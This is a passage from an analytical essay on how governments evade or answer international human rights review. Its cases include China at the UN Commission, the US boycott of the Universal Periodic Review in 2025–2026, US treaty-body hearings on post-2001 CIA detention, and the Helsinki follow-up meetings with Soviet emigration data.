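Some governments openly treated China as a special case because of its size. In 1997, Canada told the UN Commission on Human Rights that China differed from other countries because it was the most populous nation, a major economic power and a permanent member of the Security Council. Canada voted against the no-action motion but declined to sponsor the resolution. Weaker states felt the difference. The Commission's *Summary Record of the 65th Meeting* (1993) reports that, after losing a vote by 35 to 9, Sudan's delegate said the other members could hardly have done otherwise, since Sudan "was not the United States of America".

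Yet a state's power did not always determine whether the Commission criticised it. In 2000, Kate Millar of Agence France-Presse reported that the Commission had passed a resolution criticising Russia, another permanent member of the Security Council, at the same session where China avoided one. In 2004 Zimbabwe also escaped criticism through a no-action motion, according to Human Rights Watch (2004). The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (2005) shows that a motion to protect Belarus failed only because the vote was tied at 22 to 22.

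China's results in these votes also changed faster than its power did. It was hardly stronger in April 1996 than in March 1995, but it lobbied harder and its critics did less. By 2022 it was far richer than in the 1990s, but it won by only two votes. The comparison is imperfect because the 2022 draft was so modest and the Council has fewer members than the Commission had.

Few earlier drafts had failed in the Council, so China probably had protection that most governments lack. But the debate would have gone ahead if three of the 11 abstaining members had voted for it. Power seems to have helped China mainly by giving it more to offer its friends and making its critics cautious. A weaker state with loyal allies can sometimes get the same result.

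Secrecy had little to do with the outcome of these votes, because UN investigators had documented abuses in China before the 1996 vote and the UN human rights office had just published its findings before the 2022 vote. When Chen Xu described Xinjiang as a counterterrorism issue, he was disputing the Council's right to discuss it, as Russia did over Ukraine in its own review.

### What China did when scrutiny came close

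After narrowly avoiding a resolution in 1995, China improved its lobbying, while Human Rights Watch judged that China's human rights record got worse. The organisation still considers the threat of a resolution effective pressure, because China spent so much time and money on preventing one. That effort is good evidence that China cared about its standing, but it doesn't show that the pressure improved the treatment of anyone in China.

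China made some gestures when a vote was near. In February 1997 it invited the High Commissioner to visit, said it was giving "positive consideration" to signing the two main human rights covenants, and resumed contact with the Red Cross about prison visits. In November 1993 it had also said it was giving "positive consideration" to Red Cross visits, but those talks soon stalled.

Such gestures could still affect votes. When South Korea explained why it would abstain in 1997, it cited China's willingness to sign the covenant on economic and social rights. Signing the other covenant, on civil and political rights, would not have bound China to carry it out, and other states were still asking China to ratify it in 2024.

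Inboden told the podcast Democracy Paradox (2021) that China probably never meant its participation in the human rights system to change the country enough to endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. If she is right, losing a vote in Geneva might have led China to release a prisoner or sign a treaty, but it would not have persuaded the party to accept political competition.

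## Refusing review and leaving the reviewing body

A government that dislikes a review can also stay away from it. The Universal Periodic Review is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on the reviewed state at every stage. Every UN member had eventually attended its own reviews until the United States stopped attending in 2025.

### The American withdrawal, 2018 to 2026

The United States first left the Human Rights Council on 19 June 2018. Its ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, complained that UN members elected abusive governments to the Council, and that the Council failed to respond to those governments' abuses and was biased against Israel. *U.S. Ambassador to the UN Announces U.S. Withdrawal from Human Rights Council* (Behles, 2018) reports that she offered to rejoin if the Council reformed. DW's *US withdraws from UN Human Rights Council* (2018) reports that a day before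 the withdrawal, the UN's human rights chief had called the separation of migrant children from their parents at the American border "unconscionable". The timing looks suspicious, but Washington had been demanding reforms for a year by then.

The United States still took part in the review after leaving the Council. The first Trump administration submitted a report in 2020, as UPR Info's *The UPR* (2025) notes, and sent a delegation. Under President Biden, the United States won back a seat on the Council, which it held until its term ended on 31 December 2024.

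The second break went further. On 4 February 2025, in *Executive Order 14199* (2025), Trump barred the government from taking part in the Council or seeking election to it, and withheld the American share of its funding. The United States was only an observer at the time, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump signs order withdrawing US from UN bodies* (2025), so it had no seat to give up. The order does not mention the Universal Periodic Review, but the State Department later cited it as the reason for refusing that review as well. *U.S. Disengages from UN Human Rights System*, an article by the conservative advocacy group C-Fam, reports that American diplomats had already stopped contributing to other countries' reviews on the day of Trump's inauguration.

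The United States did not submit its report, which was due on 4 August 2025. Later that month, a State Department official said that taking part would imply endorsement of the Council's work and ignore its failure to condemn the worst violators, The Jerusalem Post reported. The United States did not attend its review in Geneva on 7 November.

The Council responded the same day by adopting a decision without a vote. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2025), the decision called on the United States to resume cooperation, asked the Council's president to encourage it to do so, and moved the review to 2026. The European Union expressed regret. Cuba said that Washington was afraid of the result, and China complained that the text was too weak because it did not explicitly urge the United States to submit a report. The harshest criticism came from two rivals of the United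 States, and Terman expects governments to find criticism from rivals easiest to dismiss.

The United States stayed away again on 10 November 2026. Naharnet's *UN body agrees to postpone review of US rights record* (2026), which carries Associated Press reporting, quotes a State Department spokesperson who called the Council "irredeemable" and accused it of anti-American rhetoric. The Council again acted by consensus, this time over "continued non-cooperation".

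Accounts differ on what the Council postponed. Naharnet and Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) report that it moved the review to January 2027. NPR's *U.S. boycotts U.N. human rights review for second year running* (2026) reports that it put off its discussion of how to react until early 2027. The two accounts are compatible, because setting a new date spared the Council from deciding how to respond to a state that had refused twice. A diplomat quoted in The Arab Weekly's *US to skip UN human rights review over ‘anti-American rhetoric’* (2026) described the plan as leaving the door open and hoping the Americans "come back in two years", which would be around the next presidential election.

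### Why Israel came back

Israel missed its review in January 2013. It had cut off contact with the Council in March 2012, after the Council voted to investigate Israeli settlements in the occupied territories. The Council set a new date and asked its president to persuade Israel to attend, and Israel took part on 29 October 2013. In 2025, Cuba cited the Council's decision on Israel as the precedent for handling the American absence.

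The pressure that mattered came from Israel's friends. The American ambassador to the Council, Eileen Donahoe, said publicly that Washington had encouraged Israel to attend. According to Israeli press reports, Germany's foreign minister, Guido Westerwelle, warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that a boycott would do Israel serious diplomatic damage. Western governments also had incentives to offer. They soon admitted Israel to their regional group in Geneva, which it had long wanted to join, and reportedly agreed to stay out of some of the Council's regular debates about Israel. This fits Terman's view that allies have more influence than rivals, although Israel may have returned more because of the incentives than because of the criticism.

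No government can make the United States the kind of offer Israel received in 2013. Israel relied on American and European support at the UN and wanted to join a group that its allies controlled, while the United States has no protector and already sits with the Western states. Washington wants the Council to exclude abusive governments and treat Israel differently, but its allies cannot deliver either change without the votes of many governments that oppose them. The allies also have a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington. According to The Arab Weekly, diplomats were sceptical that the Council would do much because few states want to confront the United States. The United States helped persuade Israel in 2013, and no other government has comparable influence over the United States.

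### Russia and Nicaragua

On 7 April 2022 the UN General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council over its conduct in Ukraine, by 93 votes to 24 with 58 abstentions. Russia then announced that it was giving up its seat. In October 2023 it ran for election to the Council and lost, with 83 votes against 160 for Bulgaria and 123 for Albania. A month later it attended its own review. Russia evidently still valued a seat and a hearing in Geneva, though not enough to change its conduct in Ukraine.

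The Council of Europe, a separate organisation, has a court in Strasbourg that issues binding judgments on human rights. The Council's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegation's voting rights in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. Russia stopped paying its contribution of about €33 million a year in 2017 and hinted that it might leave. In 2019 the assembly let the delegation return with full rights, although Russia still held Crimea. Supporters of the concession argued that ordinary Russians would otherwise lose access to the court, but the case is still a clear example of a powerful state escaping a penalty by threatening to leave.

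The full-scale invasion of Ukraine ended that tolerance. Russia gave notice that it was leaving on 15 March 2022, and the Council of Europe expelled it the next day. The European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty that the court applies, ceased to bind Russia on 16 September. The court can still rule on what Russia did before that date, when more than 17,000 applications against Russia were pending. But Russia had passed a law in June against carrying out judgments that became final after 15 March. When the court found Russia responsible in July 2025 for widespread abuses in Ukraine and for shooting down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, the Kremlin's spokesman said that Russia would not comply and considered the ruling void.

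Russia had never been an obedient member. It often paid the compensation that the court awarded to individuals, but it did not change the laws and practices that had led to the violations, and it refused to pay the much larger sum awarded to shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Even so, when its membership ended, some of its citizens lost a remedy that had sometimes worked.

Nicaragua, which is far less powerful than Russia or the United States, also left the Human Rights Council. It attended its Universal Periodic Review (UPR) in November 2024 and heard recommendations from states in every region. On 27 February 2025, a day after UN-appointed experts published a report on repression in the country, it announced its withdrawal from the Council. It then did not attend the session that was to adopt the outcome of its review. The Council has postponed the adoption three times, according to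 ISHR's *Human Rights Council must urgently address persistent non-cooperation with the UPR* (2026), a joint statement by human rights groups.

The Council has treated Nicaragua much as it has treated the United States, so its patience with Washington is not simply deference to power. It cannot penalize either government. Nicaragua's rulers were already under American and European sanctions and probably thought they had little more to lose.

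The need for secrecy explains very little in any of these cases. The Universal Periodic Review has no inspectors, and a government can attend and still decline to answer a question. Critics wanted to raise American strikes on alleged drug smugglers at sea, which are a security matter, but the State Department explained the US absence by objecting to the Human Rights Council itself and did not mention security.

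### Which states leave, and whether they return

States rarely leave international organisations. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, in *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, and when other states had left. Nationalist governments, often blamed for withdrawals, were not the main cause. The link with earlier departures is a reason to worry that other states will follow the American example, although states may also leave one after another because they dislike the same thing.

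In their later book, *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe exit as a self-damaging way to bargain for change. On this view, a state leaves, or threatens to leave, because it has failed to get what it wants as a member, and it may return if it gets enough of what it wanted. They also find that leaving damages a state's reputation and its cooperation with others in different fields.

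The United States followed this pattern at the International Labour Organization. It left in 1977, complaining that the organisation had become politicised, and took about a quarter of the budget with it. It returned in 1980 after judging that the organisation had improved. Haley made a similar bid in 2018 when she offered to rejoin a reformed Human Rights Council, but the United States came back without the reforms she had demanded, because a new president wanted to return. Greece left the Council of Europe in 1969, when its military government faced expulsion, and rejoined in 1974 after that government fell. A change of government at home may do more to bring a state back than pressure from other members.

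The current American refusal looks less like bargaining than the one in 2018, because the government is calling the body irredeemable rather than setting conditions for returning to it.

### What refusal costs, and who pays

The United States has faced few consequences so far. The Council cannot punish it, and the review it missed would not have been binding. The boycott did cause some embarrassment at home. Larson (2025), in *Outrage as US snubs UN rights review*, describes American local officials, including Philadelphia's district attorney and a Los Angeles County supervisor, who went to Geneva to criticise their own government. Simmons thinks this kind of domestic pressure matters most. But the officials had no government delegation to question and no accepted recommendations to take home.

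The review process has lost more. Rights groups sent nearly 200 submissions about the United States, and other governments prepared questions on matters such as abortion and the death penalty, but Washington gave no official answer to any of them. It has also withheld its share of the Council's budget. Its absence gives rivals an opening. Northeastern University School of Law's *United States Opts Out of Universal Periodic Review* (2025) cites former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan's 2011 warning that if governments with better records walked away, they would leave tyrants to call the shots. In November 2025 China presented itself as a defender of universal review and reproached the United States for a lack of respect.

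Other states' willingness to attend is harder to judge. Eric Tistounet, who was the Council's first secretary, told the Associated Press that the review is in "big trouble" if the leading global power does not show up. But the rights groups' statement of October 2026, a year after the first American absence, named only the United States and Nicaragua as failing to cooperate. Nicaragua announced its withdrawal three weeks after Trump's order, so the order might have encouraged it, but the experts' report is a more obvious cause.

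This fear also limits what the Council can do. Rights groups want it to review the United States in its absence. According to NPR, UN insiders worry that other governments would then stay away too, and that rights groups would be presenting their evidence "in a vacuum". Such a review might put some pressure on Washington, but it would also show every other government that a review can go ahead without the country concerned. ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) asks for closer scrutiny of the United States, and the American Civil Liberties Union wants the UN's human rights chief to report on the country early in 2027. Such a report would not need American consent or change the rules of the review.

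### What the attendance record shows

All 193 UN members, including North Korea, have undergone at least three reviews, according to Northeastern University School of Law. Before 2025, only Israel had failed to appear for one. Supporters of peer review can reasonably say that governments would not make this effort if they did not care what others thought of them.

A sceptic would answer that attending a review takes little more than a report and a few hours of short speeches. Nearly every government will do that much to avoid the embarrassment of staying away, but the same embarrassment is too small to make it give up a policy it values highly. If a new president sees attendance as an endorsement of a hostile body, he might consider attending worse than the embarrassment and stay away.

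The American record fits the sceptic's account well. The first Trump administration attended its review in 2020, after it had left the Human Rights Council, and the second refused once it decided that attendance implied approval. Outside pressure had not obviously weakened in between. But how little attendance demands of a government doesn't explain every case. Russia went in 2023 to face a long list of complaints about a war it had no intention of ending, and Israel returned in 2013 to a body it considered deeply unfair. Pressure can apparently get a reluctant government to attend, at least when it wants something from the other governments there.

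## UN committees and United States detention and interrogation after 2001

A government can attend a review and still deny that the reviewers have the authority to examine the subject. Between 2006 and 2023, American delegations appeared five times before two UN treaty bodies to answer for how the United States had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. At every hearing, they maintained that at least some of this conduct fell outside the treaty under review.

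After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held suspected members of al-Qaida in secret prisons abroad. A Senate committee later counted at least 119 prisoners, and found that the agency had used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on at least 39. It waterboarded three of them, bringing them close to drowning. Justice Department lawyers had approved the CIA's methods in secret memos. The UN's *Concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2006) lists other methods the United States had authorised, including stress positions, sensory deprivation, exposure to cold and 20-hour interrogations. The military held about 780 men in total at Guantánamo Bay, an American naval base in Cuba, most of them without charge.

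The case involves both a great power and a security matter, but the United States also has the independent courts and the freedom to organise that Simmons's theory depends on.

### Where and when the treaties apply

Article 16 of the Convention against Torture requires each state to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment "in any territory under its jurisdiction". The Bush administration took this to mean US territory. The Committee against Torture, which monitors the Convention, thinks it covers any place under a state's effective control, including a military base or prison in another country.

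The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The American government reads this as requiring both conditions, so the Covenant would not protect a prisoner held abroad. The U.S. Department of State's *United States Responses to Selected Recommendations of the Human Rights Committee* (2007) points out that Eleanor Roosevelt, the American delegate, proposed the wording for this purpose. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, disagrees, relying on its own past decisions and those of the International Court of Justice. The word "and" favours the American reading, but under that reading the Covenant would not stop a government from treating foreigners abroad in ways the Covenant forbids at home.

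The United States also argued that it was at war with al-Qaida, so the law of war applied instead of the human rights treaties. This argument mainly limited what the committees could ask about. It did not make torture legal, because the law of war also bans torture.

The protection against cruel treatment that fell short of torture had a gap. Human Rights First (2014) recalls that Alberto Gonzales, President Bush's nominee for attorney general, testified in 2005 that the treaty's ban on such treatment did not cover foreigners held overseas.

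### The reviews of 2006

The UN Committee against Torture questioned the United States in May 2006. According to its *Conclusions and recommendations of the Committee against Torture* (2006), the American report was due in November 2001 but arrived in May 2005. The CIA had waterboarded three prisoners in 2002 and 2003, about three years before the committee could question an American delegation about it. Lipson's point that security matters need faster monitoring than trade applies here.

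Amann (2006) notes in *The Committee Against Torture Urges an End to Guantánamo Detention* that John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, brought about two dozen officials with him. He told the experts that the United States had never agreed to let them give authoritative interpretations of the Convention. Any state could have made this argument, so it is not in itself a sign of American power.

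The delegation answered questions about intelligence work cautiously. UN Geneva's *Committee against Torture Hears Response of the United States* (2006) reports that the delegation said waterboarding was not permitted for detainees under the Defense Department's control, which left out the CIA. The delegation also said that the intelligence agencies had their own guidance and that whether secret detention amounted to torture depended on the facts.

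The delegation was much more open about abuse by soldiers. It admitted failures of leadership at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq where guards had photographed themselves abusing prisoners. It also disputed Human Rights Watch's count of 54 courts martial, saying there had been 103, with 89 convictions. This contrast fits the argument from secrecy, since the Abu Ghraib photographs had been public for two years and silence would have kept little secret.

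The committee rejected the American position on both war and territory. It criticised the "no comment" policy on secret prisons and told the United States to disclose any that existed. It also called on it to close Guantánamo and to end waterboarding, sexual humiliation and the use of dogs to frighten prisoners.

In July 2006 the Human Rights Committee considered an American report that was seven years overdue. UN Geneva (2006) quotes the delegation's "principled and long-held view" that the Covenant applied only on a state's own territory. The United States gave some information about its conduct abroad "out of courtesy", but refused to address certain serious allegations, saying that the Covenant did not apply or that the allegations concerned intelligence operations.

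The UN Human Rights Committee told the United States to close all its secret prisons, to let the Red Cross see every prisoner of the conflict promptly and to make the rules on interrogation binding on every agency. The U.S. Department of State replied in October 2007 that everyone held in the secret programme as of September 2006 had been moved to Guantánamo, where the Red Cross had access to them. It also defended the programme, quoting President Bush's view that it would remain crucial for questioning terrorists captured in future.

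### The reviews of 2014 and 2023

By the next round of reviews, President Obama had closed the CIA's prisons, and the committees turned to who should be held accountable for them. In March 2014 the United States still held that the Covenant did not apply abroad. In its *Concluding observations on the fourth periodic report* (2014), the UN Human Rights Committee regretted this position and noted that all reported investigations into the CIA programme had closed in 2012, with only a few charges against low-level operatives. The committee asked for an early reply on four subjects, three of which were security matters: accountability for past abuses, Guantánamo and surveillance by the National Security Agency.

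At the Committee against Torture's hearing that November, Tom Malinowski, an assistant secretary of state, said the government had once used methods that "any fair minded person" would believe were torture, according to Just Security's *Malinowski and McLeod statements before UN Committee Against Torture*. This was far franker than anything the delegation had said in 2006, but it concerned a previous president's programme.

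The government was less open about the details. In its *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014), the UN Committee against Torture complained of "scant information" about the secret prisons. A federal prosecutor, John Durham, had looked into the treatment of CIA prisoners and opened full investigations into two deaths, but concluded that the admissible evidence would not support convictions. Nobody was charged over the CIA's destruction of 92 interrogation videotapes either. The committee had heard that Durham's team never interviewed some of the former prisoners, and the US delegation could not say which witnesses the team had interviewed.

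The committee asked for early follow-up on the investigations, among other subjects. In November 2015, the committee received the U.S. government's *One-Year Follow-up Response of the United States of America* (2016). Human Rights Watch (2016) and the American Civil Liberties Union then sent the committee their own assessment of the response. The committee returned to the subject in its *List of issues prior to submission of the sixth periodic report*, which listed questions for the next American report.

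The United States had not changed its position on the territorial question when its delegation met the UN Human Rights Committee again in October 2023. In its *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report* (2023), the Committee repeated its earlier complaints about prosecutions and again asked for the release of the Senate's report on the CIA, of which the public had seen only a summary. The US government used the same argument about armed conflict to defend drone killings.

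Access improved somewhat. In 2014 the United States was still refusing to let the UN's expert on torture speak privately with prisoners at Guantánamo. In early 2023 it let the UN's expert on human rights and counter-terrorism visit. But the committee now wanted an early reply on abortion, freedom of assembly and voting rights, and no longer on any of the security subjects it had chosen in 2014.

### The change of legal position in 2014

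The United States gave up part of its territorial argument at the torture committee's hearing in November 2014. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Bernadette Meehan on the U.S. Presentation* said that Article 16 applied in places abroad that the United States "controls as a governmental authority", including Guantánamo and American-registered ships and aircraft. The government also accepted that war does not suspend the Convention, but said that the laws of war take precedence where the two conflict.

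The committee contributed directly to this. Before the hearing, it asked whether the United States still held the Bush administration's view, according to a New York Times passage in Bennett (2014), *The Obama Administration's Position on the CAT*. The White House says that senior government lawyers considered the committee's questions while preparing for the hearing and agreed on the changes during that work. The hearing also gave the administration a deadline for deciding its position. Obama had objected to the Bush reading as a senator, but according to the Washington Examiner's *Dems urge Obama to reject Bush-era torture view* (2014), his administration had never taken a position on it.

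It also gave people in Washington an occasion to press for the change. Slate's *Is the U.S. Leaving Itself Wiggle Room on Torture?* (2014) reports that the State Department wanted to revise the position while military and intelligence lawyers resisted. Harold Koh, the department's legal adviser until 2013, had argued in long memos that both treaties could apply abroad, and in the memo on the Covenant he cited the interpretations of international bodies as one of his reasons. In the weeks before the hearing, rights groups asked Obama for the change in a letter published by Human Rights Watch (2014). More than 30 House Democrats and several retired generals made the same request, according to the Washington Examiner's *Retired generals, activists press Obama on torture* (2014).

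The new position was narrower than the committee's. Human Rights Watch (2014) objected that the phrase "governmental authority" limited American obligations too much. The phrase would probably exclude a secret prison in a building lent by another country's intelligence service, the kind of place where the CIA had committed its worst abuses.

The change also required very little of the government. Goldsmith (2014), in *The Debate About the Extraterritorial Scope of the Torture Convention's Provisions*, points out that Congress had already banned cruel treatment of anyone in American custody anywhere in the world, so no interrogator would have to behave differently. He thought officials resisted mainly because many other treaties, including some on nuclear and chemical weapons, contain similar phrases. In *A Bit More On the Debate About the Extraterritorial Scope* (2014), he quotes a report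 that the opponents insisted they did not want to resume abusive interrogations. The committee therefore won its clearest concession after the abusive interrogations had stopped.

### What part the committees played in changing policy

The main changes in American policy came between 2005 and 2015. The last column gives the strongest conclusion the evidence supports about the committees' role in each change.

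| Date | Change | Part played by the committees |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | The Detainee Treatment Act bans cruel treatment of prisoners everywhere | None, though the Act uses the Convention's wording |
| June 2006 | The Supreme Court decides *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* | None |
| September 2006 | The CIA's prisoners go to Guantánamo, and a new army manual bans waterboarding | Possibly some added pressure |
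| January 2009 | Obama's executive order closes the CIA's prisons | Arguments at most |
| November 2014 | The government accepts that Article 16 applies at Guantánamo | Partly caused it |
| December 2014 | The Senate publishes its summary of the CIA programme | Support for a decision already close |
| November 2015 | A law limits all agencies to the army manual's methods | Arguments at most |

Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act before either committee had held a hearing on the conduct. The Abu Ghraib photographs had caused a scandal, and the Act's sponsor, Senator John McCain, had been tortured as a prisoner of war in Vietnam. But Congress took the phrase "cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment or punishment" from the Convention. This is good evidence for Simmons's claim that a treaty can give domestic reformers a rule to use, even when its committee has done nothing.

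In *Hamdan*, the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum standard of humane treatment protected prisoners in the conflict with al-Qaida. The ruling came six weeks after the torture committee's findings, but the judges had heard the case in March and relied on the Geneva Conventions and American military law. When Bush announced in September that he had moved the CIA's prisoners, he said the ruling had put the programme's future in question, and he did not credit the UN.

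It is harder to tell whether the torture committee influenced the army manual. In May 2006 the delegation told the committee that a revision was in its final stages, and one expert hoped it would prohibit waterboarding by name, which the September version did. But Congress was also discussing the draft with the Pentagon, and its members had more influence over the army than an expert in Geneva did.

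Obama's order of 22 January 2009 did almost exactly what the Human Rights Committee had asked for in 2006. It closed the CIA's prisons, gave the Red Cross access to prisoners and required every agency to follow the army manual in interrogations. But Obama had campaigned against the programme, and his election is a simpler explanation for the order than the committee's requests, which were two and a half years old by then.

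The Senate's investigation began in 2009, after senators learned that the CIA had destroyed interrogation tapes. The UN Human Rights Committee called for the release of the investigation's report on 26 March 2014, and the Senate intelligence committee voted to release the summary eight days later. Senate committee members had been arguing with the CIA over the report for months, so the UN committee's appeal is very unlikely to have been decisive.

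The 2015 law, which McCain sponsored with Senator Dianne Feinstein, put the limits in Obama's order into statute, so no later president could cancel them alone. This mattered when Donald Trump, who had promised in his campaign to bring back waterboarding, took office in 2017. Since 2006 the Human Rights Committee had wanted rules that bound every agency, but the senators drew on the findings of their own investigation.

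### Failure or slow success

The committees failed to secure accountability, and Guantánamo is still open. They asked for the prosecution of those who ordered, carried out or gave legal cover to abuse, but the United States has never prosecuted an official for using or authorising the approved methods. Victims had little more success in civil courts, where the government invoked state secrets against men such as Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen whom the CIA had seized by mistake.

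By 2015, however, the United States had adopted most of what the committees wanted on interrogation itself. A defender of review could say it worked slowly, through judges, legislators and government lawyers who shared the committees' view of the law.

The political scientist Kathryn Sikkink supports part of this defence. In *The Justice Cascade* (2011), she argues that the worldwide spread of prosecutions for human rights crimes affected even American officials, who worried about facing trial themselves. Jack Goldsmith describes the same worry in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* (2007). As head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, he withdrew the main 2002 memo on torture in June 2004, almost two years before the first hearing in Geneva. The fear of prosecution had also led officials to ask for the memos, so at first it led them to seek legal cover rather than show restraint.

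The officials who opposed the programme rarely needed the committees' arguments. Philip Zelikow, a senior adviser at the State Department, drew on American constitutional law in a February 2006 memo warning that several of the CIA's methods probably broke the new Act. Malinowski credited the media, the courts and Congress with correcting the mistake, according to the UN Committee against Torture's *Summary record of the 1264th meeting* (2014). He was addressing the committee at the time, so he would have had good reason to mention its contribution.

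Criticism may also have limited the damage elsewhere. In *Breaking the Ban?* (2019), Averell Schmidt and Sikkink found that American policy did not worsen human rights trends worldwide, but did worsen them in states that had helped with the programme, especially those with weak domestic legal institutions. The committees deserve some credit if the wider ban on torture held partly because other governments and UN bodies kept defending it, but the study cannot separate the committees' influence from that of the ban's other defenders.

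Poland, a weaker state, offers a rough comparison. It let the CIA run a prison on its territory and kept the details as secret as Washington did. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found Poland responsible for its part in the abuse of two prisoners, and Poland paid them compensation the next year. The United States, which had run the prison, was not subject to any such court. Power helps to explain the difference, since no European neighbour could make the United States accept a court's authority, but Poland also faced binding judgments, while the UN committees could only make recommendations.

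Secrecy better explains the timing of the reforms. The programme ran for years with little outside pressure, and the main reforms followed photographs, leaks and Congress's access to classified files. The committees had no investigators who could obtain such evidence. Once others had exposed the facts, American courts and politicians could act on them without the committees' help.

### Cooperation up to 2026

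Guantánamo held 148 men at the time of the 2014 hearing and 15 in January 2025, after the Biden administration had sent eleven Yemenis to Oman. But a coalition submission published by Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that indefinite detention and unfair trials had continued despite the committee's earlier findings. By 2023, some of the prisoners had spent more than 20 years there without charge or trial.

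The U.S. government's *Sixth periodic report submitted by the United States of America* (2022) was due to the Committee against Torture in 2018 but arrived in September 2021. The committee had not examined it by the end of 2025. The committee is responsible for at least part of the delay since 2021, because the UN has a backlog and is short of money.

The United States delegation was friendly when it met the Human Rights Committee in 2023, and UN Geneva (2023) reports that it promised to do more for civil and political rights. The present administration has since stayed away from the Universal Periodic Review. Leaving the Human Rights Council did not end the country's duty to report to the treaty bodies, because that duty comes from the treaties. The Human Rights Committee set a deadline of 3 November 2026 for the early reply on abortion, assembly and voting. It will send its next full list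 of questions in 2029 and plans to hold the hearing in 2031, almost 30 years after the first prisoners arrived at Guantánamo.

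## The Helsinki follow-up meetings and the Soviet Union

American reformers could take a UN committee's argument to a judge, a newspaper or a senator, but Soviet citizens had no free elections or independent courts. Simmons's theory therefore gives little reason to expect a review to change the Soviet government's conduct. When two earlier Helsinki reviews ended, many of the government's critics were in prison. But during the review that lasted from 1986 to 1989, the Soviet Union freed most of its known political prisoners and let tens of thousands of people emigrate.

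### The bargain of 1975

The Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE) brought together the United States, Canada and 33 European states. On 1 August 1975 their leaders signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political declaration with no legal force. Hechenblaikner and Brait write in *Freedom and Security*, a 2026 volume on the process, that the Soviet Union had proposed a European security conference in 1954 and again in 1966, and that Western governments insisted that any such conference also deal with human rights.

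The Soviet Union wanted other states to accept Europe's postwar borders, and it wanted more trade. The Final Act declared frontiers inviolable and promised economic and scientific cooperation. In return, Moscow promised to respect human rights and to allow more "human contacts", which meant letting divided families reunite and letting people and information cross borders more freely. The signatories agreed to meet again to review how well each had kept these promises.

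Two of the Final Act's ten principles were hard to reconcile. Principle VII committed every signatory to respect human rights, while Principle VI ruled out intervention in another state's internal affairs. A government criticised under Principle VII could therefore cite Principle VI to refuse to answer.

The follow-up meetings were a loose form of peer review. Diplomats criticised one another, mostly in closed sessions, without assessors or a list of recommendations. The concluding document needed the consent of all 35 states, so the Soviet Union could keep any condemnation out of it. But Western governments also had a veto, which they could use to withhold things Moscow wanted.

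### Counting the people who left

Emigration is a useful measure of Soviet conduct because other countries could count the people who arrived. Soviet citizens needed permission to leave, and Jews who applied often waited for years. The figures below for 1976 to 1978 and for 1980 are sums of the estimates for emigration to Israel and to the United States in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021). Most of the others come from reports by the news agency JTA, such as *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* and *Soviet Emigration Tops 71,000 for 1989 as More Go to Israel*.

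| Year | Jewish emigrants | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 14,300 | Soviet citizens form the first Helsinki monitoring groups |
| 1977 | about 16,800 | Belgrade meeting opens in October |
| 1978 | about 28,900 | Belgrade meeting closes in March |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan in December |
| 1980 | about 21,500 | Madrid meeting opens in November |
| 1981 | 9,447 | Poland declares martial law in December |
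| 1982 | 2,688 | |
| 1983 | about 1,300 | Madrid meeting closes in September |
| 1984 | 896 | |
| 1985 | 1,140 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power in March |
| 1986 | 914 | Vienna meeting opens in November |
| 1987 | 8,155 | |
| 1988 | 18,965 | |
| 1989 | 71,196 | Vienna meeting closes in January |

Large-scale emigration began before the Final Act. By Tolts's figures, about 34,800 people left for Israel and the United States in 1973, and only 13,200 in 1975, the year of the signing.

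### Belgrade, 1977 to 1978

Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, led the American delegation to the first follow-up meeting. His team raised the cases of six Soviet citizens: Yuri Orlov, Aleksandr Ginzburg, Anatoly Shcharansky, Mykola Rudenko, Oleksiy Tykhy and Iosif Begun. Orlov and ten others had set up a group in Moscow in 1976 to report violations of the Final Act, and activists in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia soon formed groups of their own.

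The fullest account is the U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Belgrade Followup Meeting to the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1978). Congress had created this commission of legislators and officials to monitor the accord, so it was hardly neutral. It reports that Soviet delegates first invoked Principle VI and avoided criticising conditions in the West. After Goldberg named Orlov, Shcharansky and Ginzburg in a full session on 9 November, they answered every such case with complaints about American society, and even brought up Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists whom Massachusetts had executed in 1927. The Americans welcomed these attacks, because a government that criticises another's human rights record can't easily maintain that the subject is off limits.

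The Belgrade meeting produced little written agreement. In its concluding document, the CSCE (1978) acknowledged "different views" on how far states had carried out the Final Act, and agreed to meet again in Madrid. A British minister told Parliament that the Soviet side had refused even to negotiate on a draft by the neutral countries (Hansard, 1978). Months earlier, the British government had said that Belgrade was not a place where anyone could resolve individual cases (Hansard, 1977).

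By May 1978 the Soviet authorities had locked up 17 of the 55 members of the monitoring groups and sent many others abroad. But Jewish emigration rose from about 1,150 people a month in 1976 to about 1,800 a month during the meeting. The government also cut the price of an exit visa from 300 roubles to 200 and let several well-known dissidents go.

Moscow was therefore making a concession on emigration that posed little threat to its rule, while suppressing the people who collected evidence against it. Each emigrant was one less critic at home, but an independent group with branches in five republics challenged the party's monopoly on politics. Hafner-Burton's statistics show a similar split between political rights and violence.

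### Madrid, 1980 to 1983

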